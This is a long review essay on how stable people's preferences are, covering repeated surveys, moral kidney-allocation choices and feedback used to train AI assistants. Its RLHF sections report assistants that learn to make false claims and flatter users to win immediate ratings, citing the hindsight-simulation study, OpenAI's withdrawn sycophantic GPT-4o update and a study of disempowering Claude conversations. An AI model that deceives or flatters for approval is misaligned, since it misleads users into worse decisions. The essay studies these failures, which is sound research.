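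### Patience at a Boston tax office

*Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (Meier and Sprenger, 2015) measured patience among clients at a free tax-preparation site in a low-income part of Boston. In 2007 and again in 2008, clients made 22 choices between a smaller sum sooner, ranging from $14 to $49, and $50 at a later date. One client in ten received what they had chosen in one of these choices. At every sum, virtually the same proportion of clients chose to wait in both years.

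Most clients took part only once, so this is weak evidence about individuals. Among the 203 people who gave usable answers in both years, 73% of choices were the same. Judging from the published figures, people chose the later payment about half the time, so unrelated answers would have matched about 50% of the time. The correlation between the two years was .46 for the choices themselves, but lower for the quantities that economists calculate from them, at .36 for the extra weight people put on the present and .25 for their monthly discount factor.

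According to their tax records, 27% of these people had their income rise by at least 30% over the year, and 17% had it fall by at least that much. Yet income, employment, family size and other personal details together explained only 3% to 8% of the variation in how people's answers changed. Meier and Sprenger suggest that much of the instability may be error.

Meier and Sprenger also simulated people whose patience never changed but who sometimes chose by mistake. With an error rate like those in earlier experiments, the simulated choices correlated .45 between years, close to the real figure. Mistakes alone could therefore explain why the real choices changed, but the simulation doesn't prove that they do. The error rate they estimated from their own data was more than three times as high and produced a correlation of only .09. That estimate is probably too high, because it treats everyone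 as equally patient and so counts real differences between people as mistakes.

The clients' preferences may also have been less stable than these figures suggest. The 203 returning clients were older and better paid than those who did not return, and Meier and Sprenger had excluded the 14% of participants whose choices contradicted one another. When they included those participants, the group results were still stable, but they did not repeat the individual comparisons.

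### Paying for cleaner water

Governments use surveys to put a money value on things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers, and often apply the results years later. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked 1,000 people in German-speaking Switzerland about paying higher water bills to remove traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from wastewater. Each person chose six times between two policies and no change, and also named the most they would pay for the greatest reduction in environmental risk across the whole country. The researchers sent everyone the same questions again 6 and 24 months later. At 6 months 304 people answered, and at 24 months 245 did.

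The average amount people named stayed stable over the two years, but the values inferred from the choices differed significantly, although both methods concerned the same improvement. As with risk, stability depended on how the researchers asked.

Researchers use people's choices to estimate how much weight they give to each feature of a policy, including its cost. Willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight on one franc of cost. If cleaner water has a weight of 0.6 and each franc has a weight of 0.02, people will pay 30 francs. Researchers can only estimate these weights relative to the noise in people's choices. If people answer more carefully the second time and the noise halves, both estimated weights double, but willingness to pay is still 30 francs. The estimated weights can therefore change even if people's preferences have not.

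Liebe and colleagues repeated a choice survey about wind power after roughly a year, and 59% of the choices were identical. The weights on the features had changed even after an adjustment for noise, but willingness to pay differed significantly for only one feature. *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay* describes another survey repeated after a year. The differences for single features were only weakly significant, but they could still produce significantly different values for whole policies, which combine several features.

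Reviewers can therefore describe this research in opposite ways. Kessels (2023), in *Stability of stated preferences*, writes that the repeated surveys mostly found similar results, whereas *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management* reports that surveys at two dates generally find significant differences. The results depend largely on whether researchers compare weights, single features or whole policies. A stable average is also weak evidence that individuals' preferences are stable, as the Boston study showed. *The Reliability of Willingness-to-Pay Responses in the Contingent Valuation Method* adds that retests of this kind do not isolate random error, which is the problem with the .54 reported above.

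### Treatment wishes near the end of life

People write advance directives to say what medical care they want if they later cannot decide for themselves, so the directives are useful only if those wishes last. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies from which they could calculate a rate of stability. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients had more stable preferences than older people without serious illness, and wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one.

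*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a newer review of 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, found much less stability. The first two assessments were at most six months apart, and follow-up lasted up to six years. In 10 of the 25 studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

Part of the contrast comes from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues classed patients as unstable if they changed their answer even once, and used the highest rate when a study reported several. The more often patients are asked, the more of them will be classed as unstable, even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose every patient has a fixed wish but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time, through a slip or a misunderstanding. After two assessments, 18% of patients will seem to have changed their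 minds, and after seven, the largest number in these studies, 52% will.

Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their preferences rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional assessment (confidence interval 2 to 12), while the length of follow-up made no detectable difference. Response noise would produce this pattern. Murali and colleagues interpret it as a sign that wishes shift quickly, and short-lived shifts would look much the same. They cite a study in which terminally ill patients reported their will to live every 12 hours, and it fluctuated with their health and emotional state. Such swings differ from both random noise and lasting changes in preference.

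Measured stability also depends on what people are asked about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports a study in which frail older people rated the importance of six aims three times over 24 weeks. While 86% were consistent about whether being comfortable was important, only 61% were consistent about extending life. Much of this gap reflects greater disagreement between people about extending life, rather than individuals changing their minds more often. Nearly everyone wants to be comfortable, so those ratings would often match by chance. Based on the published percentages, if each person's answers were unrelated over time, about 65% of people would still have been consistent on comfort and 29% on extending life.

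### What goes with a stable answer

Preferences seem to be more stable when people are familiar with a choice. Brouwer and colleagues cite research by Hoeffler and Ariely in which preferences were more stable when people had chosen repeatedly and when the choices had been difficult, perhaps because a hard choice makes people work out what they want. In the Swiss water survey, people were more likely to repeat a choice they had felt certain about. They were also more consistent on complex choices, but this link faded in later rounds, which Brouwer and colleagues attribute to learning. People also sometimes change their answer when asked again which of two patients should receive a kidney.

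The economist Charles Plott proposed that people discover their preferences through practice, so their early answers are erratic and later ones settle down. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, tested this idea with 97 economics students, who chose between gambles, practised for 24 unpaid rounds with dice and then chose again. Three of the four methods for measuring risk preference showed no systematic shift across the group, and the fourth showed a borderline shift towards riskier gambles. On the methods that required a long list of choices, students who made mistakes while recording their practice results were more likely to become cautious. Some apparent changes in attitudes to risk may therefore come from confusion about the task. The experiment had no group that waited without practising, so it cannot show how much the practice contributed.

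The evidence that reflection stabilises preferences is weaker than it first appeared. Auriemma and colleagues found that patients who had more education or had taken part in advance care planning (discussing and recording one's wishes) had more stable preferences. But people who already know what they want may be more willing to plan. Three randomised trials in the later review found no significant link between planning and later changes in preference. In another study in that review, patients who already had a plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die, which suggests that reflection can also give people a reason to revise their answers.

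Having a clear view at the start mattered more consistently. In one study in the later review, patients with no clear preference about where to die were the most likely to change their answer, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Murali and colleagues also list three studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes. In one of these, *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues interviewed 104 patients after appointments about their recent scans.

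Life events have had less consistent effects. Large changes in income barely predicted changes in patience in Boston, and nine studies in the 2014 review showed no consistent link between changes in health and changes in treatment wishes. Newer studies find links with health, though not always in the same direction. For example, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. Researchers using ordinary panels have few chances to observe the effects of major changes in circumstances. Fewer than a tenth of the Swiss respondents reported a change in their personal circumstances after six months, and fewer than a quarter did after two years. Kessels notes that only a handful of repeated choice surveys have covered a period of radical change.

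Even when answers change with events, preferences may not have changed. Meier and Sprenger cite a study by Krupka and Stephens in which people demanded more compensation for waiting as inflation rose in the 1970s. Someone who is as patient as before should ask for more dollars to wait a year if each dollar will buy less by then.

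## Repeated moral choices and the models trained on them

When a survey is repeated after a year, people's circumstances may have changed. Two studies of moral choices left much less time for such changes by asking the same people the same questions every day or two. For each pair of imaginary patients, participants chose who should get the only kidney available for transplant. AI researchers train models on choices like these so that automated decisions will reflect people's values, but they almost always ask each person only once.

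Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two small experiments of this kind, each with ten sessions of 60 choices over two weeks. They analysed the participants who answered at least half the questions, 19 of 30 in the first experiment and 52 of 82 in the second. In the second, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

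On the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three that divided the group, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time, and on the most divisive pair in the first experiment they did so 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 10% to 18% for controversial pairs, but the highest average in its tables is 14%. Only five of the 52 people gave their usual answer every time on all six pairs.

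The participants were not guessing. One pair split the group's answers 53 to 47, yet the average participant chose their own usual patient 86% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin for 20 answers would choose their more frequent patient in about 59% of them. Mouse slips are an unlikely explanation for the unusual answers, because a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), whereas careless answers would probably have been quicker.

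People changed their answers most when the decision was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. Such a model gives every feature a weight and every patient a score, and the chance of choosing one patient over another depends on the difference between their scores. On the divisive pairs, the gap between the two patients' scores correlated at .54 with how consistently the person answered.

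### A larger study with five sessions

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025; AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues used a similar design with many more people. They recruited 1,410 people for five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients and took about 22 minutes. The patients varied on eight features: child dependants, years of life gained, time on the waiting list, expected working hours, past drinking, past violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

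Six pairs of patients, ranging from easy to hard to choose between, appeared twice in every session. In one of the easiest pairs, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only 10, but the other seven features favoured the second. In a harder pair, one patient was obese but had no children, no crimes and no history of drinking. The other was of normal weight and had three children, two violent crimes and one drink a day. In the hardest pairs, all eight features differed and favoured the two patients about equally.

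Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the features conflicted. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar figures from a study of sacrificial dilemmas, in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their view on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

The kidney figures cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of the 1,227 who remained after the attention checks. Only 132 completed all five. People who return for a third session are probably more conscientious than those who leave, or care more about the question. If so, the study understates how often the original recruits would have changed their answers. It could instead overstate this if those who stayed mostly wanted the $12 an hour and hurried through. But each session contained two easy attention checks, and someone clicking at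 random would pass both only a quarter of the time.

Dropout also complicates comparisons between early and late sessions. If people who relied on simple rules were more likely to stay, participants' rules would seem to get simpler on average over time, even if nobody changed.

### Response stability and model stability

Keswani and colleagues measured stability in two ways. Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs:

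response stability = times the person chose their usual patient ÷ times they saw the pair.

Scores range from .5 to 1. They come out somewhat too high because the researchers identify a person's usual answer from the same few answers they score. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about .66 after three sessions (six answers) and .62 after five (ten answers).

Model stability uses all 60 answers from a session. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a logistic model that predicts the choice from the patients' features. They then compared two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients:

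model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is .35 ÷ .50 = .70.

A score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the person changed how they decide, because 60 answers give only rough estimates of eight weights. Boerstler and colleagues had checked the size of this problem in their own experiments by simulating a chooser who followed a fixed list of rules without error. In the second experiment, models fitted to different sessions of the simulated chooser agreed on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for real participants. They took the difference as evidence that people change their decision-making between sessions. But a real person with fixed priorities who sometimes answered close calls inconsistently, which the simulated chooser never did, would also score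 below 88.6%. Response noise could therefore explain some or all of the difference.

Models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same person in two sessions. This gap probably understates how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less estimation error.

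In the larger study, model stability fell slightly as the time between two sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text mistakenly calls this correlation positive.) Since response noise does not build up over time, the decline suggests that some participants were changing. But the time between sessions accounts for less than 2% of the variation in stability, and part of the decline could come from people still learning the task in the first session.

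### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the 404 participants into four groups at the median of each measure, so "unstable" means less stable than the typical participant. To estimate how many features each person relied on, they calculated the entropy of the features' importance in the fitted model. Entropy is 0 if only one feature matters and about 2.08 if all eight matter equally.

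| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Low entropy at the start, then lower | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Higher entropy at the start, then lower | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | High entropy throughout | Little change in priorities, but many features to weigh each time |
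| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Highest entropy, with shifting weights | Reweighting of features, or partly random answers |

The evidence for simplification in the first two groups is a modest fall in entropy across sessions (correlations of −.23 and −.19). The third group showed no reliable fall.

For the fourth group, the paper reports a correlation of .74 between the session number and the total shift in a person's weights. This is weak evidence that priorities changed, because the total adds up squared differences from one session to the next and so can never fall. Errors in estimating the weights would also make it rise. The group's high entropy is ambiguous too, because a model fitted to random answers will spread small accidental weights over every feature, and the person will seem to be weighing all of them.

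Many people in the fourth group could therefore have had fixed priorities but answered erratically. The fourth group spent less time on each choice than the third, which fits this explanation, although Keswani and colleagues also suggest that people in the fourth group may have judged each case individually.

Dropout could have affected the grouping as well. The score that groups people by model stability is a sum over pairs of consecutive sessions, so it has four terms for someone who completed five sessions and two for someone who completed three. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people who left early would tend to fall into the "unstable" groups.

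### The limit on predicting unstable answers

Suppose a person departs from their usual answer at random with probability p. Two answers to the same pair disagree when exactly one of them is a departure, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). A model does best by always predicting the usual answer, so its average accuracy cannot exceed 1 − p. The table applies this to the lowest and highest rates in the larger study and to a rate of 10%.

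| Departures from the usual answer | Disagreement between two answers | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 94% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 20% | 32% | 80% |

The same behaviour can appear as 10% instability in one study and 18% in another if the first compares each answer with the person's most common answer and the second compares the answers with each other.

The limit applies only to random departures. If someone favoured patients with children in the first two sessions and patients who had waited longest in the rest, their answers would look unstable, but a model that took the date into account could predict them all.

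The limit also varies from pair to pair. In the second experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, it was at least 99% for the uncontroversial pairs and 86% to 88% for the divisive ones. Because close decisions are the most informative about where a person draws the line between two patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, training depends most on the least reliable answers.

A model can also be right about a person more often than its test score suggests. If it identifies the usual answer to a share a of the pairs, its measured accuracy is

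a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p.

With a at 95% and p at 10%, measured accuracy is 86%. The model appears to be wrong 14% of the time, although it is wrong about the person's usual answer only 5% of the time.

### How instability affected trained models

Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the participants' answers. Two were neural networks, trained separately for each person on 80% of their answers and tested on the rest. One of these gave each patient a score and compared the scores, as in a Bradley-Terry model. The third was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which the researchers fine-tuned on half of everyone's pooled answers.

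The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was .16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one, and .11 higher than for the two groups in between. The other individual network gave similar results. The pooled language model's error rate differed by only .05 between the least and most stable groups, but it was higher than the individual networks' error rates in every group. The pooled model also made slightly more errors on the most stable group than on the two middle ones. People who apply a simple rule consistently are easy for an individual model to predict, but their rule may differ from everyone else's.

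Response noise alone could produce most of the difference of .16. Suppose the least stable group departs from its usual answers 20% of the time and the most stable group 5%, and the models correctly predict 95% of usual answers in both groups. The formula then gives measured errors of 23% and 9.5%, a gap of 13.5 points, even though the models represent both groups' priorities equally well. Noise in the training answers would widen the gap.

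The researchers then trained the Bradley-Terry network on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose with the time between the training and test sessions. The rise was significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session and narrowly missed significance for the second. This rise is better evidence that the participants changed than the difference between the groups is.

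The rise was small, however. Assuming natural logarithms, the published regression implies that, for models trained on the first session, the least stable group's error rate rose from about 27% at the tenth later comparison to 31% at the 240th. The most stable group's rose from about 15% to 17%. The gap between the groups therefore grew only from 12 points to 14, so most of the least stable group's extra error was present from the beginning, as would be expected if noise caused it.

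How to train a model on repeated moral choices depends on why people's answers change. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if their priorities have really changed, while a method that tolerates noise suits answers that are erratic.

### Fatigue, simplification and moral reflection

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because people's answers were less stable when they found a pair difficult, weighed more features or took longer to decide. The link with difficulty does not support this conclusion, because random noise alone would also make answers less stable on difficult pairs. In a Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing patient A over patient B is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the gap between their scores. Someone chooses A 95% of the time if the gap is 3, but only 73% if it is 1. The person's priorities are fixed in both cases, yet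 their answers to the second, more difficult pair are much less stable.

Longer response times are evidence against careless clicking as the main cause. They are consistent with a person who hesitates over a close decision and could choose either option, but also with someone who is rethinking what matters.

Fatigue should build up during a session and mostly disappear before the next one, about two days later. A simpler rule or a new moral view should carry over. Each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so researchers could compare disagreements within a session with disagreements between sessions. Noise affects both, so any extra disagreement between sessions would suggest that the person's way of choosing had changed. The published response stability scores pool all of a person's answers and cannot be used for this comparison, but Keswani and colleagues have released their data.

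This comparison still would not distinguish simplification to save effort from moral reflection. The people who came to rely on fewer features may have tired of the task or worked out which features they cared about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone's answers changed. They asked participants to explain their decisions, but only at the end of the fifth session. Among the most consistent participants, ratings of each feature's importance matched choices least well, probably because these participants called several features important but relied on only a few.

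In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about how they make kidney allocation decisions. Many of them used rules with thresholds, which a linear model cannot represent exactly. The best-fitting linear weights may therefore vary with the pairs shown in a session, even if the person applies the same rule throughout.

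Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, re-examined the interview transcripts, each of which contained three choices made aloud. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or discomfort with choosing, in 18 of the 20 transcripts. One person had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependant, and a patient who would live 20 and had none, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People often hesitate when they think aloud, so these signs do not prove that the interviewees would have answered differently on another day. They do suggest that a forced choice can hide a conflict between strong considerations or indifference between the patients.

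People who are undecided but have to answer might choose at random, go by the single feature they care about most, or favour the patient who resembles them. Flanigan and Si simulated each of these habits. On average, models trained on the forced answers made decisions nearly as good as the best available, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the possible range of value. In the worst cases they lost between 17% and 39%. Letting the simulated people report indecision made learning faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was .014, compared with .16 for a model that learned from forced choices alone. But this improvement assumes that people report indecision accurately, and real participants might use the option to avoid thinking about hard cases.

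Flanigan and Si add that some priorities concern how kidneys are distributed across all patients. Someone who wants parents and childless patients to receive fair shares cannot express this by choosing between two patients. A model that treats each pair separately may then fail to fit this person's answers and make them look inconsistent, even though the person's view has not changed.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that people may not know at first how they want to make such decisions, and that this may help explain why the models fitted to their choices change. They propose asking people for reasons as well as choices, and letting them see and correct the rules a model has inferred from their answers. An experiment could test their explanation by recording reasons in every session and checking whether people who change their answers also give new reasons and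 keep to them in the next session.

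## Feedback given to AI systems at once and later

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's opinions of the assistants' answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Further training then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters usually judge answers right after reading them, so when an answer gives advice, they don't yet know how following it will turn out.

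In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that collecting ratings immediately can train assistants to mislead people. Someone who rates advice immediately is predicting how well it will work, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the assistant tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and expects 0. If it falsely claims that one set has 8K resolution, and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, the shopper expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. The false answer would get the higher rating, although it leads to an outcome of −1.

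The paper defines two values for the same conversation:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a separate simulator predicts.

An assistant can raise the foresight value just by making the person more optimistic. If the simulator's predictions do not depend on what the assistant said, the assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the person to a better decision. It then gains nothing by exaggerating, though the simulator may still be wrong about the world.

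### Showing raters the outcome first

Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They tested it on small language models that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot can see all the features, but the customer cannot. The customer then buys one product or none, and the simulation reveals whether the purchase has the feature the customer needed. A judge waits until after this step to decide which of two such interactions was better.

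A larger language model acted as both the judge and the simulator, so people gave none of the feedback used in training. The researchers scored true utility as −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

When one of the models learned from immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the customers' true utility averaged −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, ratings averaged 0.41 and true utility averaged 0.18. Hindsight feedback still worked when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, with a true utility of 0.12.

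The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person used one of the chatbots for one of ten shopping tasks with a stated requirement, such as 8K resolution. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

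| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The ratings people gave before they knew the outcome hardly differed between the two chatbots, although one had served its users much worse. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations implies that about half of the people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback bought an unsuitable product, compared with 6% to 15% of those who used the other.

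The researchers had told participants what to look for, so the participants' preferences had not changed between the two ratings. Response noise does not explain the difference well either. People who used the hindsight-trained chatbot also gave two ratings, and their average barely moved, so being asked again does not by itself lower a rating. The first rating measured how good the advice seemed, and the second measured how good it seemed once participants knew whether it was true.

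This is strong evidence that people giving immediate ratings do not mark down false claims they cannot check. The study provides less evidence about advice on whether to leave a job or a partner. In the shopping tasks, the success of the purchase depended on one fact, and learning that fact almost determined the second rating. Participants could only ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and the chatbots' replies had been generated in advance.

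### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters can also change their ratings without learning anything new. Developers, like the researchers who model moral choices, usually ask each rater only once, so they can measure how often raters disagree with one another but not how often each would answer differently if asked again.

Two raters who agree on 75% of comparisons might each have fixed opinions that differ on a quarter of the pairs. Each would then give all the same answers if asked again. Or they might share the same opinions but each depart from them at random 14.6% of the time. By the formula given earlier for departures in the kidney-allocation studies, they would then disagree on 2 × 0.146 × 0.854 = 25% of pairs, and each would also contradict their own earlier answers 25% of the time.

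Raters may disagree because they have fixed and opposing opinions, or because they share an opinion but answer erratically. Only asking them the same question again can distinguish these cases. Collecting more answers from the same people will help to reveal a shared opinion, but it will not settle whose opinion the assistant should follow when raters have opposing ones.

To measure how much learning an outcome changes people's ratings of advice, studies of hindsight also need a comparison group that rates the same advice twice without learning the outcome. The participants in the shopping study who bought nothing could serve as this group because they received no new information between their two ratings, but the published averages combine them with the buyers.

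### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and gave immediate ratings more influence over its behaviour. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the update reached all users by 25 April. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

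In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, OpenAI said the model was sycophantic because the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight but did not explain how it would measure it.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and described short-term feedback as one of several causes. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers,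 so the new signal had probably amplified the problem.

Immediate reactions also affected the decision to release the update. A small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as ratings and patterns of use, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

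The episode fits the mechanism that Liang and colleagues describe but is weak evidence for it. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on how much each contributed. It also did not report whether the users who had liked the update during the test later changed their minds, so the complaints after the release could have come from other people. The shopping study avoided this problem by following the same people from one rating to the next.

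### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They say a conversation has "disempowerment potential" if it could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. A conversation can have this potential without causing harm. For example, someone who asks an assistant to write every message to a partner may still fully endorse the messages they send.

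A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe forms of each problem appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe forms were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment were rated positively more often than average.

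By contrast, conversations received substantially fewer positive ratings than average when the transcript contained signs that a person had already acted, or made a value judgment, against their own values. Some people in the wider study had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives and then regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

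The study did not follow anyone's opinion over time, so it does not show that people liked the advice at first and regretted it later. Users rated whole conversations, and the conversations with high ratings were not earlier stages of the ones with low ratings. The advice in the regretted conversations may have been worse from the start. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify these conversations, and a user who writes that the assistant made them do something stupid is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

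The study probably misses most regret that develops slowly, because the researchers could detect regret only when a person expressed it in the same conversation. People who regret a message a month later have little reason to return to say so. In the December sample, about 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs of actions that conflicted with a person's values. Sharma and colleagues treat such figures as a likely lower bound.

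People who had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, gave higher ratings than average. Most said they still believed it and did not express regret. Asking for their rating a month later would not help if they still believed it then. The buyers in the shopping study lowered their ratings because someone told them what they had actually bought.

Companies combine users' approval with other training signals, so it does not automatically shape an assistant's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used the preference model to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share of disempowering ones. The preference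 model did not favour such answers as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

### How people judge their own reliance on AI

Companies also learn from how much people use a product. OpenAI's A/B tests include patterns of use as well as ratings. But people may use an assistant in ways they would rather not. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLMs as Oracles* when they showed 52 people an analysis of their own chat histories.

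The participants had donated about 140,000 prompts. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to identify personal questions in which people treated the assistant as an authority, for example by asking it to make a decision or judge who was right. They distinguished these from requests for help with the person's own thinking, such as asking for a good place to start, where the person wanted a possible approach and not a final answer. They also left out messages in which people only described their feelings, to avoid exaggerating how often people deferred to the assistant.

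Participants had underestimated how often they used AI in this way. After seeing their personal reports, many were surprised and dissatisfied, and said they intended to do it less. Yet their histories showed that such requests had made up a growing share of their personal questions.

They may have judged the individual answers correctly and still been dissatisfied later, since a person can be glad of each piece of advice but dislike having asked for so much of it. As with the memory-experience gap, some of the difference comes from asking about different stretches of time, because a thumbs up concerns one conversation and the report covered a long period.

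The report may also have encouraged the reaction, because people who see their questions sorted by how much judgment they handed over could easily infer that they should hand over less. Intentions are also weak evidence of what people will do. Most of the Amsterdam employees who chose fruit a week in advance took something unhealthy when the time came.

### Luck and other problems with later ratings

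A later rating draws on more information, but some of that information can mislead. People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how easy the result was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They may then blame an assistant for failing to predict something nobody could have predicted. Some of the people who regretted sending a message had been rejected or blocked by the recipient. If the reply had been kind, they might have thought the same message expressed their feelings well.

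When raters compare outcomes in pairs, luck can bias their preferences as well as add noise. Suppose cautious advice always gains a person 1 unit, while risky advice gains 2 units nine times out of ten and loses 50 units the tenth time. The risky advice is much worse on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2 units), yet raters who see one outcome of each will prefer it in 90% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would score the risky advice higher, because the choices record how often each option wins but not the size of the gains and losses. Someone who understood the odds would have judged the advice more accurately before seeing the outcome.

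This problem hardly arises in the shopping study, where a television either has 8K resolution or does not. It could matter for investments or medical treatment, where good advice sometimes leads to bad outcomes. Showing raters many simulated outcomes of the same advice would help, if they can take them all in.

Liang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for hindsight that makes strong assumptions about raters. Suppose each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward in any period can vary by at most R. After a rater has seen N periods of an outcome, the unseen future can change the difference between two options by at most

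γᴺ⁺¹ × R ÷ (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 periods and 0.05 after 50. So with enough hindsight, a rater's choices come as close as desired to those of someone who could see the whole future. But the argument depends on the assumptions that raters judge an outcome by the discounted sum of its rewards and that their preferences stay fixed. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial did not judge it by adding up its moments, and what people base their judgments on also changes with delay.

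Immediate reactions can contain information that people lose when they reflect. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. Similarly, someone disappointed by an AI assistant's recommendation may learn from that feeling what they preferred, even if a month later they have found reasons to be content with the choice.

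### Changes an assistant has to infer

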